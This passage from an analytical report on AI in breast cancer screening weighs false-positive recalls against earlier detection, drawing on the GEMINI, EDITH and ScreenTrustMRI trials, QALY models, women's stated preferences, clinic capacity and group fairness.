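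The sensitive setting is better only if p is below 10%, which is the share of its additional recalls that find cancer. The stricter setting is better when p is between 10% and about 22%, and above that neither is worth using.

The calculation so far leaves out the burden of the 449 reviews. Vickers and colleagues account for the burden of a test itself by asking how many people one would test to find one case. If a service would do at most 5,000 of these reviews to find one more cancer, then 449 reviews offset about 9% of the value of finding it, and the break-even p falls from 10% to 9.2%. The reviews make little difference because most took less than 30 seconds.

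The instructions to the reviewers also implied a value of p, though nobody specified it. The team told them to recall women with visibly suspicious findings and those with subtle changes that might point to cancer. When the reviewers took between one and two minutes to decide, they recalled 19 women, two of whom had cancer, so they were evidently willing to act on a chance of about one in ten when in doubt.

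This comparison depends on a single cancer. If the stricter setting had also caught it, the sensitive setting would have recalled more women without finding any more cancers, and would have been worse at every value of p. If there had been two such cancers among the ten women, the break-even point would have doubled to 20%. The 95% confidence interval for one in ten runs from about 0.3% to 45%, which includes almost any value of p a reasonable person could choose.

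Vickers and colleagues argue that someone who has to choose now should take the option with the higher expected benefit, even if the difference is not statistically significant. That is sound advice for a service that can't delay its choice of setting, but a confidence interval this wide is also a good reason to keep counting. If the same pattern held in about 160,000 women, there would be about 150 of these additional recalls, and the interval would narrow to roughly 6% to 16%.

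The trade-off between false positives and earlier diagnosis can also change within the same centre. Mia marked 14.6% of the women for recall in GEMINI, compared with 13.0% in an earlier study of stored images from the same centre. The researchers suggest that natural variation or a change in the mammography machines' software could explain the difference. The supplier had recommended recalibrating the model before GEMINI, but time and governance constraints prevented this.

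### More cancers without more recalls

The added read alone raised recalls by 11.3%. The researchers also simulated combining it with a second use of the model, in which the model replaced the second reader whenever its result matched the first reader's decision not to recall a woman.

That second job reduces recalls, because in routine double reading some women are recalled only because the second reader was suspicious. In the simulation, removing that reader from the agreed cases cut recalls by 12.2% and missed none of the cancers that routine screening had found. The centre would have recalled about 60 fewer women through this change and 55 more because of the added read.

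The combination that the team had named in advance as its main analysis would have found 10.4% more cancers with 0.8% fewer recalls. Human reading would have fallen by 31% if one person did each added review, or by 19% if three did. Three other combinations also beat double reading on every measure of accuracy. They would have found 8.5% to 9.4% more cancers, cut recalls by 2.9% to 5.6%, and reduced human reading by 33% to 36% with one person doing each added review. The remaining six would all have raised recalls, by up to 12%.

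A workflow that finds more cancers with fewer false positives has a higher net benefit at every value of p, so people can prefer it to double reading without agreeing on how many false positives are acceptable for each extra cancer found. The MASAI trial comes close to this too, since it found more cancers at the same specificity. People need to agree on that number when a service chooses between two workflows that are both better than its current one. In GEMINI, using the stricter setting for the added read in the main combination would again avoid nine false-positive recalls but find one fewer cancer.

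The evidence is weaker for the combinations than for the added read, because only the added read affected anyone's care. Readers might behave differently if they knew that no colleague would look at most of their cases, or that software would recheck them. The conclusions held when the researchers reran the main analysis with nine extra cancers instead of 11, but they do not yet have three years of follow-up for interval cancers. Mia also could not process roughly one examination in ten, so the gains across all women attending would be smaller.

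### The margins in the EDITH trial

A much larger British trial, EDITH, will test similar workflows on live cases. According to its ISRCTN registry entry, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), the trial will include 660,000 women at about 30 screening centres, with enrolment planned from May 2026 to November 2028. Women take part unless they opt out.

The researchers will randomise whole clinic days to one of three arms. In the first, two people read each mammogram as usual. In the second, a model replaces the second reader. In the third, the model scores each mammogram first. One person reads those with low scores, two people read those with high scores, and those with very high scores always go to arbitration. The researchers will also randomly assign one approved AI product to each centre.

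The trial sets margins for its two main outcomes, cancer detection and recall. The researchers will regard one more cancer detected per 1,000 women as meaningful. They chose that figure to match the difference seen in MASAI. They will accept up to two more recalls per 1,000 women, a limit they set after consulting other researchers and representatives of patients and the public. If English services screened 2.15 million women a year at exactly these margins, they would find 2,150 more cancers and recall 4,300 more women.

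Reading the two margins together as a trade-off of two recalls for one cancer would imply a stricter standard than any screening service applies. One of the two recalled women would have the cancer, leaving one false positive per cancer, so p would be 50%. In Aberdeen's routine screening, nearly four in five recalled women did not have cancer.

The margins are two separate tests, and an arm could pass or fail either one for reasons that have little to do with the balance between them. The table applies both margins to results from GEMINI and to two invented results, as if each difference were known exactly.

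| Result, per 1,000 women | Extra cancers | Extra recalls | Extra false positives | Detection margin | Recall margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEMINI, sensitive added read | 1.0 | 5.1 | 4.0 | met | not met |
| GEMINI, stricter added read | 0.9 | 4.1 | 3.2 | not met | not met |
| GEMINI, main combination | 1.0 | −0.4 | −1.4 | met | met |
| Invented: a very good model | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | met | not met |
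| Invented: a useless model | 0.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | not met | met |

The very good model fails on recalls even though three-quarters of its additional recalls find cancer, while the useless one passes even though it only calls back more healthy women. The recall margin is a sensible cap for a trial, protecting clinics and women from a large increase in recalls, but it doesn't measure how many false positives anyone would accept to find one cancer.

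The people consulted on recalls helped to set a limit on harm, while the figure for detection came from the result of another trial, MASAI. That result shows how large an improvement is possible, but not how large it would need to be to justify a given number of recalls.

EDITH should eventually supply much of the data needed to weigh false positives against earlier diagnosis. The secondary outcomes listed in ISRCTN include interval cancers, workload, costs, cost-effectiveness, and the type, size and grade of the cancers found. However, the first analysis will come before the interval cancers are known.

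### Counting in years of healthy life

Health economists measure both the harm of false positives and the benefit of earlier diagnosis in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). A QALY is a year of life weighted by the person's health during that year, so a year at 90% of perfect health counts as 0.9 QALYs. The loss from a false positive is the drop in quality of life multiplied by how long it lasts.

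Hill and Roadevin (2026), in *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection*, simulated 100,000 women invited to NHS breast screening from the age of 50. The simulation assigned each woman an age at death from other causes. It also assigned some women a cancer, with dates when screening could first detect it and when symptoms would appear. It then followed the women through screening, treatment, recurrence and death under four ways of reading mammograms. For the AI's accuracy, Hill and Roadevin took the relative change found in the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial and applied it to British figures.

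| Who reads | QALYs gained per woman | Change in cost per woman | Breast cancer deaths per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people (current practice) | – | – | 1,545 |
| One person and AI | 0.00019 | −£31 | 1,506 |
| Two people and AI | 0.00023 | +£73 | 1,491 |
| AI alone | 0.00009 | −£160 | 1,535 |

A gain of 0.00019 QALYs is an average of about 100 minutes of healthy life per woman invited, with nearly all women gaining nothing and a few gaining years. For AI alone, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 0.00077 QALYs to a gain of 0.00094, so the health effect could easily be either a loss or a gain.

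The gain from replacing one reader is so small that a modest rise in false positives could cancel it. If each false-positive recall takes away d QALYs, the gain disappears when the average woman has 0.00019 ÷ d more false-positive recalls over all her years of screening. Spread over seven visits, that is about a seventh as many per visit.

Published values of d vary widely. *Simulation modeling for stratified breast cancer screening* reviewed the assumptions in earlier models and found that most implied a loss of 0.33% to 1.15% of a year's quality of life, with one outlier at 11%. Many of these values came from assumptions or expert interviews. *Disutility associated with cancer screening programs* (Li, Severens and Mandrik, 2019) reviewed studies that had measured the loss and found results from 0 to 0.26 QALYs in breast screening. The better studies tended to report smaller losses, and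 assumed values were often higher than measured ones.

Pillay, Guitard and colleagues (2024), in *Patient preferences for breast cancer screening*, pooled more recent measurements for the Canadian task force that writes screening guidelines. They estimate that quality of life drops by 0.07 while a woman waits for further tests. Once she knows the result was false, they estimate with low certainty that the drop is 0.03 to 0.04, which is about the smallest difference the Canadian public would consider important. These drops must be multiplied by a duration to give QALYs, so two rows of the table include one.

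| Assumption about a false positive | d (QALYs lost) | Rise that cancels the gain, per 1,000 women over a lifetime | Same, per 1,000 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drop of 0.07 for two weeks, then full recovery | 0.0027 | 71 | 10 |
| Low end of most earlier models | 0.0033 | 58 | 8 |
| High end of most earlier models | 0.0115 | 17 | 2.4 |
| A drop of 0.07 for two weeks, then 0.035 for six months | 0.020 | 9 | 1.3 |
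| The outlier | 0.11 | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| Highest measured value | 0.26 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The EDITH trial's limit of two more recalls per 1,000 falls in the middle of this range. If the harm from a false positive lasts two weeks, a service could reach that limit and still keep most of the health gain. If a false positive also causes mild worry for six months, two more per 1,000 visits would cancel the gain. The statistical uncertainty in the 0.00019 figure, from 0.00015 to 0.00022, matters far less than the uncertainty about d.

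If d were zero, as the rather insensitive general questionnaire in the DMIST study suggested, no number of false positives would cancel the gain.

### What the QALY model assumed about recalls

Each rise in the table starts from the false-positive rate in Hill and Roadevin's simulation, which is probably lower than today's. In ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist and AI together recalled 4% fewer women than two radiologists and found 4% more cancers. If English screening saw the same changes, it would have about two fewer false-positive recalls per 1,000 visits.

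Hill and Roadevin included a loss of quality of life for each false positive, so some of their 0.00019 gain may come from fewer false positives. If that loss is at the high end of the range in most earlier models, a rise of 2.4 false positives per 1,000 visits cancels the gain, and a service that replaced a reader with AI without reducing false positives would have very little health gain left.

They also assumed that the cancers AI finds have the same mix of stages and the same rate of overdiagnosis as those that people find. If AI finds more harmless cancers than people do, the true gain is smaller than they estimated. They left out any effect of AI on women's anxiety or attendance.

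Most of the case for replacing a reader in this analysis is financial. At the £20,000 per QALY that Hill and Roadevin used, the health gain is worth £3.80 per woman and the saving is £31. Suppose each extra false positive leads to an ultrasound at £68 and reduces the woman's health by 0.0115 QALYs, and one in four leads to a biopsy at about £390. False positives could then rise by almost 13 per 1,000 visits before the change stopped being cost-effective, but any rise above 2.4 per 1,000 would leave the women's health worse on balance. In principle the NHS could spend the savings on better care for somebody else. A programme that relied on this argument should tell the women it screens.

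Other models give different cost results. Hill and Roadevin report that an earlier British analysis, *Cost-effectiveness requirements for implementing artificial intelligence technology* (Vargas-Palacios, Sharma and Sagoo, 2023), found that replacing one reader could be cost-effective if the software was accurate and cheap enough. In *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore*, AI alone gained the most QALYs and missed 85 cancers instead of 144, but it produced 4,097 false positives and cost 1.35 million Singapore dollars more than double reading. In Hill and Roadevin's model, AI alone saved money. The two teams assumed different software and health systems, so their results need not agree.

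### From QALYs back to p

The QALY figures can also be used to calculate p, because they measure both the harm of a false positive and the benefit of finding a cancer. In Hill and Roadevin's simulation, replacing a reader found 219 more cancers per 100,000 women and gained 19 QALYs in total. That is about 0.087 QALYs, or a month of healthy life, for each extra cancer. The figure is low partly because economists discount future benefits, so a year of life at 75 counts for less than half as much as a year at 50.

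If a false positive causes a loss of 0.0033 QALYs, the ratio of harm to benefit is 0.0033 ÷ 0.087, which makes p about 4%. If the loss is 0.0115 QALYs, p is about 12%. The benefits and harms of the sensitive setting in GEMINI balance when p is 10%, so the benefits outweigh the harms over most of this range but not at the top.

The Singapore figures imply a gain of about 72 QALYs for 59 fewer missed cancers, or 1.2 QALYs each, which is 14 times as much. This suggests a much lower p, of 1% or less, which would clearly favour the sensitive setting. These are rough divisions of published totals, but they show that researchers disagree as much about the value of finding a cancer as about the harm of a false alarm.

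### How many false alarms women would accept

Researchers can instead ask women directly. Pillay and colleagues describe two American studies in which women judged whether 50 more false positives were acceptable in return for finding two cancers earlier, which is almost exactly the choice a more sensitive model presents. That is 25 false positives per cancer, or a p of just under 4%. In one study, 86% of 1,570 women found this acceptable. In the other, which recruited mostly from minority and underserved groups, 76% of White women did, compared with 59% of Hispanic women and 54% of Black women, and about a quarter of the Black and Hispanic women were unsure.

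Other studies measured how many false positives people would accept for each death prevented. In an American survey from 2000, 80% of respondents would accept 100 false positives, 63% would accept 500, and 37% would accept 10,000 or more. In a French study of 810 women, 92% would accept 10 false positives that led to a biopsy, but only 63% would accept 20 and 48% would accept 30.

Comparing these answers with GEMINI requires a guess about how many deaths finding an extra cancer would prevent. In Hill and Roadevin's simulation, screening prevented one death for every 5.6 extra cancers it found. At that rate, nine false-positive recalls per cancer is about 50 per death prevented. If 12% to 25% of those women had a biopsy, there would be 6 to 13 biopsies per death prevented. Most women in both studies would accept those numbers.

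The evidence therefore leans towards the sensitive setting, but there are reasons to discount it. Researchers recruited the women in the two American studies when they came for a mammogram, and many of the women greatly overestimated the chance of finding a cancer at one visit. Opinions can also shift when people learn more. Pillay and colleagues describe a citizens' jury in New Zealand in which ten of 11 women changed their minds and opposed publicly funded screening for women in their forties. In a small American study, the share of women who intended to be screened fell from 85% to 49% after they watched a video about benefits and harms. Both the jury and the video study concerned an age group for which the benefit is small, and most women in their fifties still favour screening once informed.

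### When the clinic is full

Vickers and Elkin's net benefit assumes that a service can act on every positive result. Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023), in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, adapt it for services that can't, and call the result the realised net benefit. In one of their examples, a model selects patients for intensive care but only three beds are free, so any patient it selects after the third gains nothing. In another, the hospital can convert surgical beds for patients at very high risk. This recovers some of the lost benefit, but false positives in those beds carry a heavier penalty.

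The same reasoning can reverse the result in Aberdeen. Suppose the clinic could see only 45 of the women recalled after the added read, and saw them in the order their letters went out. At the stricter setting, it would see all 45 recalled women and find ten cancers. At the sensitive setting, 55 women would be recalled, and the clinic would find nine cancers on average among the 45 it saw. The stricter setting would then be better at every value of p, because the additional recalls would take places from women who were more likely to have cancer.

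The clinic could avoid this by seeing the most suspicious cases first, and the sensitive setting would then do no worse than the stricter one. Or it could open an evening session for the other ten women. If the strain on staff made each false positive in that session count double, the sensitive setting would be better only if p were below about 5%, instead of 10%.

Breast clinics differ from intensive care because a woman who doesn't get an appointment this week will get one later, so a full clinic delays the benefit but seldom eliminates it. The example therefore exaggerates the loss, but it leaves out patients with symptoms, who use the same clinic and also wait longer.

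QALY models usually ignore limits on clinic capacity. Hill and Roadevin apply a fixed NHS price to each scan and biopsy, which is realistic only if clinics can do more of them at that price. *Quantifying the Impact of Capacity Constraints in Economic Evaluations* added staffing and other limits to an existing analysis in precision medicine. A shortage of pathology laboratory staff alone raised the cost per QALY to £40,322 and reduced the value estimated in the original analysis by £808,746. A screening programme could do the same with its own figures for clinic appointments.

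### Objections to a common scale

Many people find it wrong to weigh a few anxious weeks against a death at all. If d, the QALYs lost per false positive, is 0.0115, about 870 false positives add up to ten QALYs, which might be what one woman loses by dying early. Someone may reasonably reply that bearable worries never amount to a death, however many women have them.

The objection is weaker because nobody knows in advance which women will have a false alarm and which will benefit from an earlier diagnosis. Before her mammogram, each of the 10,889 women in Aberdeen had about one chance in 11,000 that the sensitive setting would find a cancer the stricter one missed, and about nine chances in 11,000 that it would give her an additional false alarm. She can weigh those chances for herself, as she weighs a small risk of an accident against the convenience of driving. A programme that refuses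 to compare the two must still choose a cut-off.

That reply works only for people who could gain from screening as well as lose by it. It doesn't apply to a patient with symptoms who waits longer because of the extra recalls. It also doesn't show that QALYs are the right scale. A committee could judge a plain list of the extra cancers, recalls, biopsies and hours of clinic time without adding them up. It could still use the formula to check whether its judgement implies a p of 4% or 40%.

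A second objection is that an average hides how unevenly the harm is spread. The average false positive is mild, but about 5% of the Norwegian women whom Gram and colleagues interviewed called theirs the worst thing that had ever happened to them. Suppose, for illustration, that those women each lose 0.1 QALYs and the others each lose 0.007. The average loss is then about 0.012 QALYs, but one woman in 20 bears more than 40% of the total harm.

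This is a good argument against reporting only the average, and it is fairly easy to address. A service can give more weight to false positives that end in a biopsy than to those that end with one more scan, and calculate net benefit separately for different groups of women. EDITH will report outcomes by age, ethnicity, breast density and socioeconomic status. No calculation can settle whether a severe harm to a few people should count for more than the same total harm spread across many, and a programme has to decide that openly.

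The hardest objection to answer is that women do not share one value of p. A woman with young children may want every suspicious speck investigated, while another dreads needles and would wait. A doctor can ask a single patient what she prefers, but a screening programme has to choose one operating point for hundreds of thousands of women. Their preferences can differ widely. Among the French respondents, about one woman in 12 would not accept even ten false-positive biopsies for each death prevented, while nearly half would accept 30.

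Vickers and colleagues suggest looking first for an option with the highest net benefit at every reasonable value of p, since people who disagree about p can still agree on that option. If the best option depends on p, they would call the model's benefit unproven or limit its use to situations where a particular range of preferences applies. GEMINI's main combination would pass this test against double reading if it performed in practice as it did in simulation. The choice between its two settings would not pass in a population where some women's p is below 10% and others' is above it. In that case, a programme can do little better than pick the setting that suits most informed women, publish the p it implies, and tell the women it invites how many false alarms to expect.

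## When an algorithm chooses who gets further tests

After human readers have cleared a batch of mammograms, a model can select some of the women for another test, such as an MRI scan. Most of these women have no cancer, and nobody has seen anything suspicious on their images, so it is harder to say which of them have had a false alarm. MRI scans are also scarce, so giving one woman a scan can mean that another doesn't get one.

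### Judging an image or predicting a cancer

Most of the models described so far assess whether a mammogram shows signs of cancer now. Others predict who will develop cancer in the next few years, including women whose breasts are healthy today. Imaging Technology News' *Researchers* (2026) describes a study in which risk scores changed across successive mammograms and differed between women who developed cancer and those who did not.

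A model can also estimate how easily a woman's breast tissue could obscure a cancer. AISmartDensity, the software that chose women for MRI in the ScreenTrustMRI trial, combines all three estimates. Salim and colleagues trained one part on mammograms of women without cancer, to identify those likely to be diagnosed within five years. They trained a second part on radiologists' opinions of how hard normal mammograms were to read, and a third to distinguish mammograms with cancer from normal ones. The software averages the three scores and adjusts for age.

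Each reason for a high score suggests a different response. If the mammogram shows possible signs of cancer, a radiologist could look at it again. If the tissue is hard to see through, the woman needs another kind of scan. If her long-term risk is high, she may need more frequent screening, because a single extra scan could come years before there is anything to find.

Of the 36 cancers that MRI found in the trial, 16 were in women who scored higher for hidden cancer or long-term risk than for signs of cancer. A second look at the mammogram might have been enough to find some of the other 20. Salim and colleagues planned to test this, since a second look would cost far less than an MRI scan.

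### When a correct forecast leads to an unnecessary scan

A model that marks a healthy woman's mammogram as cancer has made a mistake, but a model that estimates risk can be wrong only across a group. If it gives each of 100 women a 6% chance of having a hidden cancer and 94 turn out to be healthy, it has made no mistake. Its forecasts would be wrong if, for instance, 20 of the women had cancer, or none did.

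The 94 women still had a scan they didn't need, so a programme should count them. It could define a selection as a false positive if the woman has the extra test, the test finds no cancer, and she has no cancer diagnosed up to and including her next routine screen.

This definition gives sensible results in most cases. If a woman has a clear MRI scan and finds a lump 14 months later, selecting her was correct, and the programme should record the cancer as one that the scan missed or that grew afterwards. If her cancer appears after four years, the selection counts as a false positive, even though a five-year forecast would have been correct. That seems right for a single scan, which could hardly have found a cancer four years early. A programme that offered yearly scans for five years would need to count cancers found over all five years.

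A woman who declines the scan does not count as a false positive under the definition, but she has still had a letter telling her that she may be at higher risk. Programmes should count these women separately. An overdiagnosed cancer also counts as a success under this definition, as it does under the usual ones.

Up to 523 (94%) of the 559 women who had an MRI scan in the trial were false positives in this sense. For 464 of them the scan was clear, so they had an injection and about 12 minutes in the scanner but no recall. A programme should report these women separately from the smaller number whose scans were wrongly marked as suspicious, because a false alarm after the scan is much more frightening than a clear result.

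### The ScreenTrustMRI trial

Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm enrolled women in the trial from April 2021 to April 2023, and the final results appeared in *The Lancet* in November 2026. *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar* (Gudmundsson, 2026) reports that the software scored 59,810 women with normal mammograms and rated 4,555 (7.6%) as high risk. The interim report by Salim and colleagues gives slightly lower numbers and reports what happened to the women at each stage.

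| Stage | Women |
|---|---|
| Normal mammogram, scored by the software | 59,354 |
| High score | 4,103 (6.9%) |
| Invited to the trial | 3,821 |
| Agreed to take part | 1,315 (34% of those invited) |
| Randomly assigned to MRI | 663 |
| Had the scan | 559 (84%) |
| Recalled after the scan | 95 (17%) |
| Had a biopsy | 71 |
| Had breast cancer | 36 |

Of the 71 biopsies, 35 found no cancer. The other 24 recalled women had no biopsy, nearly always because ultrasound could not locate a finding that was probably harmless. The hospital scheduled them for repeat MRI scans at 6, 12 and 24 months, so some waited up to two years for a final answer after a normal mammogram.

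The trial's main outcome was late or missed detection, measured by counting interval cancers, invasive cancers larger than 15 mm, and cancers that had reached the lymph nodes. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports a rate of 4.8 per 1,000 women in the MRI group and 26.1 per 1,000 in the other group over 27 months, which included the next routine screen. In groups of this size, that is about 3 women compared with 17.

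The difference is 21.3 per 1,000, so offering MRI to about 47 women prevented one late or missed detection. With so few cases, the true number could be from about 30 to 125. Since some women did not have the scan, 47 offers led to about 40 scans. At the trial's rates, the hospital would recall seven of those 40 women, take biopsies from five and find cancer in two or three.

The size of the effect depends partly on how the researchers counted failures. MRI found cancer in the lymph nodes of three women, and about a quarter of the tumours it found measured 17 mm or more. The three or so failures in the MRI group can't include all of these, so the count seems to leave out cancers that the extra scan detected. Counting them as late detections would have made the gap between the groups much smaller. But most of the gap came from a fall of 19.4 per 1,000 in interval cancers, which this problem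 does not affect.

Women in the comparison group presumably knew that software had given them a high score. Some may have checked their breasts more carefully or asked for tests, and any cancer they found before the next screen would have counted as a failure even if it was small. The trial also took place at one hospital, and the team that ran it had developed the software and applied for a patent. A second trial by a different team elsewhere would make the result much more secure.

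Overdiagnosis is harder to judge. MRI found 36 cancers, but the MRI group had only about 14 fewer late or missed detections. As with the extra cancers in MASAI, the other 22 could be a mix of earlier diagnoses and overdiagnosis. Only five of the 36 were purely in situ, which is somewhat reassuring. In a separate study of high-risk women, MRI found more early-stage cancers than mammography but did not reduce the rate of advanced cancers, according to AuntMinnie's *Screening breast MRI may be considered for high-risk women* (2026). That would be expected if some of the extra cancers were harmless.

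Gudmundsson notes that researchers need longer follow-up to show whether the scans reduce deaths, and that they have yet to study whether the scans are cost-effective. Regulators have not approved the software for use in clinics.

### Choosing women by breast density

Before AI, researchers chose women for extra scans mainly by breast density. Dense tissue raises the risk of cancer and hides it on a mammogram. In the Dutch DENSE trial, researchers invited women aged 50 to 75 with extremely dense breasts and a normal mammogram to have an MRI. *The paradox of MRI for breast cancer screening* reports that 59% of the 8,061 invited women accepted. Many of those who declined were put off by the scan itself, according to *Re-attendance in supplemental breast MRI screening rounds of the DENSE trial*.

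The table compares the first scans in the two trials. The DENSE biopsy figures come from The ASCO Post's *How effective is supplemental MRI screening for women with extremely dense breasts*.

| | DENSE (density) | ScreenTrustMRI (AI score) |
|---|---|---|
| Women scanned | 4,783 | 559 |
| Recalled | 454 (9.5%) | 95 (17.0%) |
| Recalled without a cancer diagnosis | 375 (7.8%) | up to 59 (10.6%) |
| Biopsies that found no cancer | 221 (4.6%) | 35 (6.3%) |
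| Cancers | 79 (1.7%) | 36 (6.4%) |
| Purely in situ | 15 of 79 | 5 of 36 |
| False-positive recalls per cancer | 4.7 | up to 1.6 |

A woman who had a scan was somewhat more likely to have a false alarm in ScreenTrustMRI than in DENSE. But selecting women by AI score found far more cancers for the same number of scans. The trial's senior researcher puts the rate at one cancer for every 15 scans, compared with one for every 60 when women are selected by breast density (Strand, 2026, *Forskningsrapport*).

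Salim and colleagues assume that an MRI scan costs ten times as much as a mammogram. On that assumption, finding one cancer costs as much as about 155 mammograms with AI selection and about 600 with density selection. Routine screening in Sweden needs about 200 mammograms to find one cancer. These figures leave out the cost of recalls and biopsies.

Interval cancers fell from 5.0 to 2.5 per 1,000 among all the women invited in DENSE, and by an estimated 4.3 per 1,000 among those who had the scan. The fall of 19.4 in ScreenTrustMRI is several times larger, but the trials are not directly comparable because ScreenTrustMRI randomised only women who had already agreed to take part, and these volunteers may have had a higher risk than other women with the same score. Nobody has randomised women between the two methods of selection.

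Breast density and AI scores select mostly different women. In the Swedish data, the software gave a high score to only 682 of the 5,515 women with extremely dense breasts, and five-sixths of the women it selected would not have qualified for DENSE. A country that switched from density to AI scores would therefore stop offering further tests to most of the women who had been offered them.

Both trials' false-positive rates come from women's first MRI scans. In the second round of DENSE, false positives fell from 79.8 to 26.3 per 1,000 scans, partly because radiologists had earlier scans for comparison. Cancers detected fell from 16.5 to 5.8 per 1,000, because the first round had already found many of them. A programme that used ScreenTrustMRI's first-round figures to plan for repeated scans would probably overestimate both false positives and cancers detected.

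The DENSE trial's main results, reported in 2019, were good evidence for MRI in women with dense breasts, but health systems had too few scanners and staff and have not adopted it. *The paradox of MRI for breast cancer screening* gives cost, limited availability and the extra assessments as the reasons.

### A fixed score or a fixed number of scans

A programme with few scanners can limit demand by offering a scan to every woman whose score is above a set value, or by ranking the women by score and offering scans from the top until its appointments are full.

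ScreenTrustMRI used a fixed cut-off score of 1.97, which selected the top 8% of women in older data but 6.9% in the interim results. A fixed cut-off treats women with the same score alike, but it doesn't control how many scans the hospital has to provide, because that depends on who attends screening and how many accept a scan.

Suppose a service screens 50,000 women a year and has 1,000 MRI appointments. The table shows what happens under each rule as uptake changes. In ScreenTrustMRI, 34% of invited women agreed to take part and 84% of those assigned to MRI had the scan, which makes uptake about 29%.

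| Women who accept and attend | Scans needed if the top 6.9% get an offer | Women offered a scan if the service fills 1,000 appointments |
|---|---|---|
| 29% (as in ScreenTrustMRI) | about 1,000 | about 3,450 (6.9%) |
| 59% (as in DENSE) | about 2,040 | about 1,700 (3.4%) |
| 80% | about 2,760 | 1,250 (2.5%) |

If the programme offers further tests to every woman above a fixed score, the appointments happen to match demand at the lowest uptake, but women wait for months if uptake doubles. If it instead adjusts the cut-off to fit a fixed number of appointments, there is no queue, but a woman's chance of an offer depends on how many others accept. When more accept, the cut-off rises and she may lose her place even though her risk is the same. Women with the same risk would also be treated differently in two towns with different numbers of scanners.

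Ranking is awkward in practice because women attend throughout the year, and the service can't wait until the end of it to see who scored highest. It has to estimate a cut-off in advance and adjust it every few weeks, so a score high enough for a scan in March might not be high enough in June.

A sensible compromise is to use the net-benefit calculation described earlier to set a minimum score, below which a scan would do more harm than good, and to rank only the women above it. The service would then leave appointments empty if too few women had enough to gain. It should also reserve time for follow-up, since at the trial's rates 1,000 first scans would lead to about 170 recalls, 127 biopsies and up to 130 repeat MRI scans over the next two years.

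### What women with low scores give up

The general problem is to get the most benefit from a limited number of tests. If bᵢ is the expected benefit of a test for woman i, and cᵢ is the staff or scanner time it takes, the service wants to:

maximise the sum of bᵢ over the women tested, while keeping the sum of cᵢ within capacity

The solution is to rank women by bᵢ ÷ cᵢ and work down the list until capacity runs out. The ratio for the last woman tested is the benefit from the last unit of capacity. Testing anyone with a lower ratio would take capacity from someone who stood to gain more from it.

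The quality of the ranking depends on how well it estimates each woman's benefit from a scan, but a cancer risk score estimates only her chance of cancer. A woman with a high score may gain little from a scan, because the next mammogram would find her cancer in time or because the cancer would never harm her. A model that learns from diagnosed cancers gives these cancers the same weight as the dangerous ones.

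Programmes can use the same method to set the time between screens. Suppose a programme screens everyone every two years and wants to screen 1,000 high-risk women every year instead. It needs 500 more mammograms a year, which it can get by moving 3,000 low-risk women to a three-year interval. If the high-risk group then has two fewer late diagnoses a year and the low-risk group has one more, the total falls by one a year. But the change still harms the low-risk woman whose cancer is found late because of it, while the benefit goes to women in the high-risk group.

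If 3% of visits end in a false-positive recall, the low-risk group also has 15 fewer of these recalls a year and the high-risk group has 15 more. High-risk women therefore get more of both the benefit and the harm, which is easier to defend than giving the benefit to one group and the harm to another.

In ScreenTrustMRI, women with low scores went on having mammograms as usual, but other designs reduce the human reading of low-scoring mammograms. In MASAI, these mammograms had one reader instead of two. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian simulation in which a model read first and radiologists read only the high-risk examinations. Human reading fell by about 70%, but the programme would have missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening, all of them in women with low scores.

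A "low risk" score can also give false reassurance. Gudmundsson reports late or missed detection in just under 3 per 1,000 women with low scores. The software is good at ranking, since this is about a ninth of the rate in high-scoring women who were not offered MRI. But about 55,000 women had low scores, so roughly 160 of them had a late or missed detection. At the rate seen without MRI, the 4,555 high-scoring women would have had about 119. More than half of the late or missed detections would therefore have been in the low-scoring group, where offering MRI only to high-scoring women could not have prevented them.

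### Who bears the false positives

A model can change which women have false positives even if the total stays the same. In the study by Kelly and colleagues, the Google model flagged 7.1% of first-time attenders, which was fewer than the first human reader flagged and fewer than the 8.5% the services recalled after arbitration. Among women who had attended before, the published totals imply that the model flagged about 6.4%, compared with 4.5% for the first reader. Using the model would therefore mean flagging fewer first-time attenders and more returning women, probably because it can't use returning women's earlier images.

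The equipment at a woman's clinic also affects her chance of being flagged. The model flagged 10.9% of women imaged on a newer type of machine and 6.3% of those imaged on an older one from the same manufacturer. If a service used one cut-off for both, women at some sites would have many more false alarms because of the machine.

Kelly and colleagues also checked whether a given score meant the same chance of cancer in different groups. The model somewhat over-flagged women of Asian ethnicity and women aged 50 to 59, mostly at cut-offs outside the range that the services would have used. Kelly and colleagues found no systematic pattern of harm to any group, but the evidence for small groups is weak. Only 21 of the 1,132 women of mixed ethnicity had cancer, and the researchers estimate that a reliable comparison needs 150 to 200 cancers found at screening in each group. The services also recorded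 ethnicity inconsistently.

At first screens, which in England take place in the early fifties, the model's flag rate was low compared with a human reader's, but the model over-flagged women in their fifties compared with older women who had the same score. Both results can hold because a model can improve on human readers for younger women and still give them more false alarms per cancer than it gives older women.

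### Why three kinds of equality conflict

People might reasonably ask that a test have the same sensitivity, false-positive rate and PPV in every group. With equal sensitivity, women with cancer have the same chance of detection whichever group they are in. With equal false-positive rates, healthy women have the same chance of a false alarm. With equal PPV, women who are recalled have the same chance of having cancer.

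A test generally can't meet all three conditions if cancer is more common in one group than in another. The PPV formula from the start of the report can be rearranged as:

PPV ÷ (1 − PPV) = (sensitivity ÷ false-positive rate) × (prevalence ÷ (1 − prevalence))

If two groups have the same sensitivity and false-positive rate, the first bracket on the right is the same for both. If their prevalence differs, their PPVs must then differ too. The only useful exception is a test with no false positives.

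The table shows two invented groups of 10,000 women.

| Group | Cancers | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Cancers missed | False positives | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 90% | 4.0% | 5 | 398 | 10% |
| B | 100 | 90% | 4.0% | 10 | 396 | 19% |
| A, stricter cut-off | 50 | 76% | 1.7% | 12 | 167 | 19% |

If the test has the same sensitivity and false-positive rate in both groups, a recalled woman in group A is about half as likely to have cancer as one in group B. A stricter cut-off for group A makes this probability (the PPV) equal in the two groups and spares 231 women a false alarm, but the test then misses seven more cancers.

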